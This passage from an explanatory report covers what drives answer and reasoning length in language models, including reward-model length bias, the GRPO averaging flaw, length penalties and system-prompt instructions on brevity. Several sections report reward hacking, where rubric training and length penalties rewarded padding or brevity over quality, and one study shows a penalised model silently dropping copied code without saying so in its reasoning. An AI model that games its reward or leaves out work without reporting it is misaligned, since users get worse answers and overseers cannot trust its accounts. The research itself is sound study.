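After findings like these, developers built training data meant to remove the preference for longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this worked in five reward models. Four are recent and rank near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth is older and based on DeBERTa.

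The team used school math problems, whose answers can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they had a small Llama model write a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a rewrite of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
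|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model didn't reliably score correct answers above wrong ones when both had ordinary lengths, but it usually did when the correct answer was long. Its 83.7% therefore mostly reflects the classic bias towards longer answers.

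All four newer models show the opposite bias. They were worse at recognising a correct answer when it was wordy, and AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer of ordinary length above a long correct one in 44% of cases. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the old bias went too far. A small model wrote the long versions and may have made some explanations worse, which could account for part of the drop. But the same model also wrote the concise answers, so poor writing probably doesn't explain a drop of 25 points.

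The direction of the bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with answer length, with a correlation of 0.267. DeBERTa's correlation was 0.611. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some of the longer answers may have been more complete. A reward model can therefore give a solved equation a lower score for padding and still give longer answers higher scores overall.

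Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activity for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction representing length. They then removed this direction from the model's activity before it computed its score. When the correct answers were verbose, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to chance. The correction barely changed Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

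### What happens when developers correct only length

The obvious way to shorten answers is to penalize length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and repeated each run with four random seeds.

The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy stayed the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable sign of whether an answer was correct. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it.

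Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where developers penalise one shortcut to a high score and training shifts to another. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already mark down phrases of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Such phrases also make answers longer, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop them.

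The experiment shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy, because the runs without it stayed at the original level. It doesn't show that the missing doubt was the reason, since a shorter answer may also leave out steps that help a model recall a fact. The model was also small, and a larger one may have more unnecessary text to cut before its accuracy falls.

Testing only for length bias can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the effect. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the team compared answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, all four newer reward models gave lower scores to longer answers after the correction, and three had a stronger bias than before. Comparisons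 within a prompt matter more because training compares possible answers to one prompt at a time. The team also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind and found that none came with enough evidence that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

Other corrections have had side effects too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrained reward models on extra pairs in which a padded, vague or otherwise worsened answer always lost. The models' disagreement with people then fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, but by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had no excess bias on those last two features, so the correction pushed them too far.

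Length may also be linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because it takes longer to explain to someone why they were wrong. A penalty on length could therefore encourage flattery, although it had no significant effect on flattery in the team's training runs.

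### Useful detail and padding

People may simply want longer answers, in which case a reward model that favours length has learned a real human preference. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of length from that of content, because longer answers usually contain more content.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, did this with descriptions of photographs. One photograph shows three girls playing a video game. The padded description includes the words "there are a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity". The informative one adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and play on a Nintendo Wii with wheels. Thirty people compared padded and informative descriptions of matched length and clearly preferred the informative ones. The team also found that longer descriptions identified the picture more precisely when people had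 written them, but a model's padded descriptions showed no such trend. Length is therefore a reasonable sign of content in human writing, but not when a model can add words without adding information.

The same separation is possible for answers to questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one weakness at a time, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. On average across five weaknesses, people slightly disliked the added weakness, with a correlation of −0.12 between its presence and their choices. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36. When models judged the pairs, padded answers won 60.1% of comparisons.

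AI judges can recognise when an answer is more complete, even if they also favour length that adds no content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares two tests. In one, a model expanded an answer without adding facts. In the other, researchers cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. Three of the AI judges leaned towards the padded answers, but they also chose the full answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases.

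Experts' preferences also carry information about quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order in about 67% of comparisons, while scores from a rubric, a list of separate criteria, matched it in about 54%. In medicine, however, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with lower safety scores.

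People seem to want longer answers when the extra length is useful, and they sometimes reward longer answers whose content they can't check. But they don't always choose the longer answer. Lambert attributes the high rating of Meta's Llama 3 models in public voting to a more enjoyable personality, with answers that were more succinct and clever than other models' at the time.

### Rubrics reward every added point

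Some developers now replace the question "which is better?" with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. This can keep padding from raising an answer's score. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers from two families of writers. One family wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Among answers to the same question, longer ones did score higher, because they covered more of the criteria.

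Training against a rubric can still encourage long answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, rewarding it for the weighted share of criteria that each answer met. Every criterion in their data described something an answer should contain, so an extra paragraph could raise the reward but never directly lower it. Such criteria were associated with longer answers that were more densely packed with claims. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The team didn't vary length separately, so the link between extra length and lower quality is only a correlation.

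*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a version of rubric training made answers 42% shorter but no more appropriate, so cutting length didn't repair the damage done by the reward. In the same paper, the untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness, a model trained to imitate the example answers in a rubric dataset scored 66.3, and a model trained to satisfy the rubrics scored 25.3. The examples showed the model complete answers, including where they ended, while the rubric only counted the points an answer included.

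### Why similar base models end up with different styles

The worked example shows how easily laboratories could end up with models that differ in style. Suppose three laboratories start from the same base model, which writes the longer of two equally good answers half the time, and all use β = 0.1. If the first laboratory's judges choose the longer answer 60% of the time, its model will write that answer 98% of the time. If the second laboratory's judges choose it 55% of the time, its model will write it 88% of the time, and if the third's choose it 45% of the time, its model will write it 12% of the time. Users would notice the difference between the finished models, even though most people wouldn't notice a difference of ten or fifteen points between the groups of judges.

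Instructions to judges could easily cause differences this large. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgements, define verbosity relative to the question. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. A laboratory that collects verbosity ratings separately can decide how much length should count, whereas one that only asks which answer is better gets a single judgement that mixes length with everything else.

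Laboratories also differ in how they check and correct their reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from real votes in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A laboratory that runs such a test is more likely to notice a bias towards length, and may then correct it too little or too much. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but the verbose answers lowered one's accuracy by 25.0 points and the other's by 7.5. Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, but assistants trained with them would probably face different pressure to be brief.

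Developers make the last choice after training, when they decide which saved version of the model to release. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that AI judges rated best at chat. If another laboratory had released one of those other versions from the same training run, its users would probably have found the model chattier.

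## How reinforcement learning changes the length of reasoning

Training on example answers and human preferences mostly shapes the visible answer. The length of the reasoning before it depends more on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### One training step

A widely used algorithm for this training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. Suppose the problem is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes eight solutions. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group:

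Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of solution i, and Âᵢ is its advantage. If four of the eight solutions are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and the tokens of the wrong ones less likely. If only two solutions are correct, each has a larger advantage, +1.73, because correct solutions are rarer in the group, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

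*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that this reward is the same for a correct answer whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000. A model that checks 408 six times loses no reward for the extra checks, and it gains reward if they occasionally catch an error. This doesn't yet explain why reasoning often gets much longer during training.

### The averaging flaw in GRPO

Part of the explanation is an accident in the algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined the quantity that GRPO tries to raise:

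objective = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ]

G is the number of solutions in the group, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in solution i. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability of token t after the update with its probability before, and the clip limits how far one update can push it. The flaw is the factor 1/|oᵢ|, which spreads each solution's advantage over its tokens. The weight on each token is then:

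| | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, advantage +1 | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong solution, advantage −1 | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

Each token of the long wrong solution gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours long solutions among the wrong ones and short solutions among the correct ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the model fails, so the flaw should lengthen reasoning most when the problems are hard.

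The fix, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by the solution's length. A token in a wrong solution then carries the same weight whether the solution is 500 tokens long or 5,000. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or almost never solves. Another algorithm, DAPO, also gives every token in a group the same weight, by dividing by the group's total number of tokens.

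Liu and colleagues tested the fix by training a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers at first got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward was rising more slowly, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. The flaw in GRPO therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the growth.

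The flaw was also easy to introduce by accident. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain the flaw, and all five averaged over the length of the response anyway.

The flaw affects some models more than others. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that the original GRPO was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and left its wrong answers much longer than its correct ones. It was stable on a model of similar size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This is probably because the Qwen model's attempts at a single problem varied far more in length, so dividing by length weighted them much more unevenly. The standard deviation of the lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen model and 0.45 times for the other.

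### Does reasoning grow because it helps?

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, the model's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose, and it rechecked its work more often. Many people concluded that the model was learning to reflect and that the extra length improved its accuracy.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The base model behind R1-Zero already wrote such reflections before any reinforcement learning, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in an answer about Pascal's triangle. R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

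In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that long reasoning comes mainly from the way training computes its loss. They used PPO to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5. The answers still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Since no answer was correct, success on the problems can't explain why the answers grew.

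Their analysis explains the result. When the algorithm's setting λ is below 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

where T is the number of tokens and R is the final reward minus the reward the algorithm expected just before the end. With R = −0.5 and the common setting λ = 0.95, this comes to 10/T, which is 0.02 for 500 tokens and 0.002 for 5,000. A model that is going to fail can reduce its loss tenfold by failing at greater length. If R is positive, the sign flips and shorter answers have the lower loss.

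Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about GRPO. They object that dividing by length doesn't by itself show a bias, because a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. In the table above, 500 tokens at −0.002 and 5,000 tokens at −0.0002 both add up to −1. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the answer less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. But a negative advantage also makes every other token in that answer less likely, so the net effect is still unclear. The experiment with Dr. GRPO is better evidence because changing the formula changed the lengths, although the change removed two terms at once.

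Both accounts predict that failure lengthens reasoning and success shortens it. Fatemi and colleagues tested the second half by giving two small reasoning models more PPO training on just eight mathematics problems, with no length penalty. They chose problems that the models could solve at least occasionally. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, changed as follows:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
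|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

The first three tests are competition mathematics, and the fourth has multiple-choice questions on science and engineering. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4% only because of a gain on the fourth test, while the model lost between one and three points on each mathematics test. The gain may partly reflect better formatting, since training also penalized answers that weren't in the required box. The team also chose the saved versions of the model for their short answers. Still, the model's reasoning shrank by more than half with only a small loss of accuracy in mathematics, so a large part of the original reasoning can't have been necessary.

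The two explanations can both be right. Fatemi and colleagues accept that a model that keeps writing will sometimes reach a correct answer, and that training then reinforces the long attempt. But in their account, the model's responses grow longer before the extra length is useful, and it becomes useful partly by luck.

The mix of training problems therefore strongly affects answer length. A laboratory that trains on many problems slightly too hard for its model should get a wordier model than one that uses problems its model often solves, even if neither laboratory considers length. Problems that the model never solves have a different effect under GRPO, because every answer in a group with no correct answers has an advantage of zero. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect the cause is the remaining term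 in the loss, which keeps the model near its earlier behaviour and is smaller for short answers.

### Putting a price on length

Developers who want shorter reasoning can put length into the reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use this reward:

reward = 1[correct] × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std))

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are those of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, the rewards are:

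| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | 1 − 0.2 × 0.269 | 0.946 |
| Correct, average length | 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.900 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 1 − 0.2 × 0.731 | 0.854 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the long correct answer and a wrong one is 0.854, about nine times the gap of 0.092 between the short and long correct answers. As long as α is below 1, even the longest correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

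Because the formula compares answers only with others to the same problem, it doesn't penalize the model more for a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens than for an easy one that needs 300. But it also keeps favoring shorter answers, however short they already are. If all of the model's answers become half as long, the average answer still scores 0.900 and the shorter ones still score more.

Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised model that can learn any distribution of answers. When they trained two small DeepSeek models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, the models did lose some accuracy. With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one point. On AIME 2024, which is much harder, α = 0.2 shortened its reasoning from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and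 lowered its accuracy by two points. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, reduced accuracy noticeably more, probably because length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

The models also learned to save more tokens on problems that needed less reasoning. With α = 0.2, the model used 77% fewer tokens on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K than one trained the same way without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on AIME. The original model reasoned for more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?", while the new one used only a few tokens.

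### Why some penalties ruin a model

The same penalty can work or fail depending on the algorithm around it. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the shortest answer gets an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

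and α has disappeared. A tiny penalty then pushes as hard as a large one. In the multiplication example, 1.73 was the advantage of a correct answer when six of the eight attempts had failed, so training would treat being shortest among eight correct answers as an equally big success. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Their method therefore subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide.

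In the NVIDIA study *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) also blame the optimisation, not the penalty. They used the crudest penalty, cutting answers off at a token limit. After they made several changes to the algorithm, including normalising rewards over the whole batch, output length fell by more than 70% and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method they compared.

But the form of the penalty matters too. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports runs in which the model maximised its reward for brevity while its accuracy fell to zero. It recommends replacing penalties with a fixed token budget, within which length isn't penalised. That recommendation seems too broad, because Arora and Zanette's penalty didn't cause such a collapse. In their formula, a wrong answer gets no reward however short it is, so a model can't increase its reward through brevity alone.

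The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that suggests search queries. Brief reasoning can mean that the request was easy to interpret, or that the model ignored the input and fell back on a common search. Longer reasoning can include a step the model needed, or it can just be repetition. A fixed penalty per token doesn't distinguish between these cases. Rewarding a target length is no better, since a model can reach the target by repeating itself. Under continued pressure to shorten its reasoning, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to keep its queries tied to the input.

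*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that combining length and correctness in one reward tends to make answers collapse on easy tasks or suppress needed reasoning on hard ones. Its method computes the two rewards separately and applies the length reward only to correct answers. This cut token use by up to 60% on easier tests and preserved long reasoning on hard ones.

### The best length is often in the middle

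These studies mostly measure how much shorter a model's reasoning can get before its accuracy drops. Nohara and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning is better at all. They trained many versions of three small models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base) and changed only the method and strength of length control. For each model and task, every version trained on the same problems for the same number of steps.

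The team trained the first model with five methods. Two of them, GRPO and DAPO, had no explicit length penalty and differed here only in how they averaged over tokens. The third was Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The fourth, ALP, penalizes each token more on problems that the model usually solves, and the fifth gives short correct answers more weight in the update. The team trained the other two models with only DAPO and ALP. They tested the trained models on four sets of mathematics problems, and the first model also on programming, with 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

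In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty got 19.5% right with more than 12,000. Qwen3-4B-Base showed the same pattern on all four mathematics tests and in programming. The effect was milder in Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

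Nohara and colleagues grouped each model's attempts at a problem by final answer and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The share of problems on which it was correct, called mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising or was falling.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Two versions of a model try each of two problems ten times. On problem B, the short version gives the same wrong answer in all seven of its failed attempts, while the long version gives a different wrong answer each time it fails.

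| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts on problem A | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct attempts on problem B | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Accuracy over all attempts | 60% | 55% |
| Problems where the most common answer is correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The long version is right less often on a single attempt, but its wrong answers no longer match each other, so the correct answer wins the vote on both problems. Nohara and colleagues measured this scatter as the share of attempts that didn't give the most common answer. Scatter rose with length in the longest-reasoning versions. In several cases it was also high in the shortest versions, but that was because they had no consistent answer.

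A user who asks a question once may therefore do best with a model that reasons at medium length. A user who asks it many times and takes the most common answer may do better with a model that reasons at greater length, though every attempt will use more tokens.

The team used the first model to rule out some simpler explanations. The pattern remained when every version had the same training time, so the shortest versions weren't worse just because they had processed less text. It also remained when the limit on test answers doubled from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, so the longest versions weren't losing points mainly because they hit the limit.

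On AIME 2025, however, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy there may peak at a length beyond those tested. The best length thus depends on the problem as well as the model, and results for models this small may not hold for much larger ones. A length penalty could also make a model's answers more consistent in some way other than by changing their length, which would produce the same curve.

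### Side effects of a length penalty

Two researchers looked for such changes by training Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's penalty on mathematics and testing it on unrelated tasks. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they ran only one attempt per problem at each stage.

One task was to count the spelling errors in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained a single mistake, "independant". The original model usually checked every word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% after training with α = 0.4. In half of its failures, the trained model had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found nothing. With 100 attempts per model, a drop of ten points is suggestive but not conclusive. When the researchers told the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking every word.

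Another task was to move one function out of a long piece of code and return the whole program. The most heavily penalised version moved the function but often stopped copying the code soon afterwards. When the researchers rearranged the program so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered completely. The model seems to have skipped only code it could have copied word for word, and it never mentioned the omission in its reasoning.

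The penalty also made three models refuse curtly more often and explain their refusals less often when given 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. The share of requests they complied with barely changed.

The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where it switched to the hinted answer. As a welcome side effect of training with the penalty, its reasoning more often stated that it had relied on the hint. An earlier test had found the opposite, but it only searched for words like "professor", which also appear when a model mentions a hint and claims to ignore it. Shorter reasoning tends to disclose the use of hints more often anyway, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 41% of the increase. They didn't find out what explained the rest.

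In 100 ordinary conversations, an AI judge rated the penalised and unpenalised versions similarly on tone, confusion, invented facts and amount of information. The harm in these tests was limited, but applying the penalty to mathematics clearly changed how the model approached spelling and code.

### Rewarding parts of the reasoning

A penalty on total length discourages useful checks as well as pointless ones. A more precise method would reward the reasoning steps that help and discourage the rest, but it would need a way to identify them without a person reading every line.

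*Know When to Stop* proposes DASH, a method that splits a solution wherever the model states an answer and rewards or penalises each part separately. Suppose a model works out that 17 × 24 is 408, then changes its final answer to 418. GRPO would discourage the whole solution, including the correct multiplication. DASH mildly encourages the reasoning that led to 408 and discourages the reasoning that led away from it, with a penalty that grows towards the end of that part. If the model confirms a correct answer several times, each confirmation gets a smaller reward than the one before.

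The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.65% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 56.88% |
| GRPO | 56.95% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% |

The simple bonus for brevity did no better than plain GRPO, and on AIME 2024 it left the model less accurate than before training. DASH helped on average, but on AIME 2025 Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% without it and 47.5% with it. In its correct solutions, the model noticed and resolved contradictions about twice as often with DASH as with GRPO. The team describes the reasoning as longer but more productive, so a method can reduce overthinking without reducing length.

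Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, adjust an existing length penalty according to what each passage of reasoning does. A small classifier labels passages as setting up the problem, calculating or changing approach. The method reduces the penalty by up to 10% for passages that set up the problem and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence word for word.

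This cut the average response from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, or 3.13%, and left accuracy at about 62.07%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.08% to 87.67%. On its own, a heavier penalty for repetition removed only about ten tokens, so nearly all of the small reduction came from the labels. The starting point already had a penalty for reasoning after the first correct answer, so there may have been little left to cut.

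### What developers report about their own models

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 show that they deliberately choose how heavily to penalize length. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a reward that combined an outcome check, a length penalty and a term for keeping to one language. It also released V3.2-Speciale, a second model of the same size. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and "with a reduced length penalty during RL".

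DeepSeek (2025) offered two models with different trade-offs between capability and length. It presented V3.2 as balancing reasoning and length for daily use, and Speciale as stronger on complex tasks but using more tokens. The two models aren't a controlled comparison, because Speciale also had different training data and an added method for mathematical proofs.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a method called Toggle, which alternates between phases with a token budget and phases without one, so the model learns to be brief but can still use long reasoning. Toggle cut output tokens by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

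*StartLux-Decision* (2026) gives figures for this kind of choice in a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before making decisions. Its length penalty applies only beyond a threshold number of tokens. On decisions that need a lot of calculation, a threshold of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy to 52.9%. Removing the penalty raised accuracy to 61.7%, but made the reasoning 40% longer, and about a third of it reached the 4,096-token limit. The developers chose a threshold of 3,072 tokens, at which about a tenth reached the limit. Another team could reasonably have accepted more unfinished answers in exchange for accuracy, or given users more control over reasoning length through an effort setting.

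## How system prompts and effort settings change the same model

Two people can ask the same model the same question and get answers of very different lengths, because the model usually receives more than the question. In a chat app, the company that makes the model puts its own system prompt before the conversation. A business that builds a product on the model writes a different one. A developer who uses the programming interface (API) may send no system prompt, and can change the verbosity and effort settings.

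| What the model receives | Who chooses it | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | The company that makes the model, in its own apps | Length, tone and format of the visible answer |
| Operator's system prompt | The business or developer | Whatever the operator asks for, including length and the order of reasoning |
| Verbosity setting | The developer | Detail in the visible answer |
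| Effort setting | The developer, or the user in some apps | Reasoning tokens, and sometimes the visible answer |
| Output limit | The developer | Where the text stops, finished or not |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps on a page called *System Prompts*, which states that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API. An instruction to be brief can therefore shorten Claude's answers in the apps without affecting its answers in software that other developers build on the API.

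System prompts can change more than style. Anthropic reports that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had some weaknesses in conversations about suicide and in child safety, and that it largely addressed them by updating the claude.ai system prompt. Developers who use the API have to write similar instructions themselves.

### Anthropic's instructions on length

The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise". When asked for an explanation, the model should give a high-level summary unless the person wants more depth. A few sentences are enough for a simple question, and the model can mention that it has more to add. It should use only the formatting needed for clarity, and none in friendly or emotional conversations.

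Anthropic used to ask for longer answers. In its 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in an older copy of its *System Prompts*, it asked for concise responses to very simple questions but thorough ones to complex questions. Someone who asked Sonnet 4 and the newer model how inflation works might therefore get a shorter answer from the newer model, even if it can answer more questions about the subject correctly.

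*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the Fable 5.1 prompt with the Fable 5 prompt and found that the instruction to be brief was new. The old prompt allowed unrequested lists only if they were "essential for clarity", a rule that appears in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (Breunig, 2026), while the new prompt allows them if they help. Anthropic changed the model and the prompt together, so a user who noticed shorter answers couldn't tell which change caused them.

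Claude Opus 5 is a cleaner example, because Anthropic changed its prompt without releasing a new model. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) contains versions of the prompt from July, October and November. All three include a request for brief answers, but the October version adds instructions to prefer short, direct sentences and avoid stock phrases. Anyone comparing Opus 5 in the app in September and in November was therefore comparing the same model under different instructions.

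The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt doesn't mention. The model described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from extra blocks of instructions that also cover memory, web search and other features. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, so this isn't proof, but Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts unpublished. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code.

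### Quoting a puzzle before solving it

Anthropic's published system prompts once included an instruction for altered riddles. Under the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), before solving a classic puzzle, Claude "quotes every constraint or premise from the person's message word for word" to confirm that the puzzle isn't a new variant. The October 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a similar instruction and gave the reason: "Sometimes Claude can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles".

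In the riddle of the farmer and the two chickens, the boat holds one person and two animals, so both chickens fit. The riddle doesn't mention any animals that can't be left together. If a model first copies out the riddle's conditions, a series of crossings like the one in the original puzzle fits less well with what it has just written, so the model should be less likely to recite it.

In the same Sonnet 3.7 prompt, Anthropic asked the model for the shortest answer it could give, but made an exception for a kind of question on which it expected careless mistakes. The prompts for Sonnet 4, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 don't contain the puzzle instruction. Since October 2026, the Opus 5 prompt has even told the model to generally avoid quoting the user's message, because quoting can seem rude. Newer models may check the premises in their reasoning tokens, or they may need the reminder less. The prompts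 aren't enough to determine whether either explanation is right, or how many mistakes the old instruction prevented.

### Verbosity and effort settings

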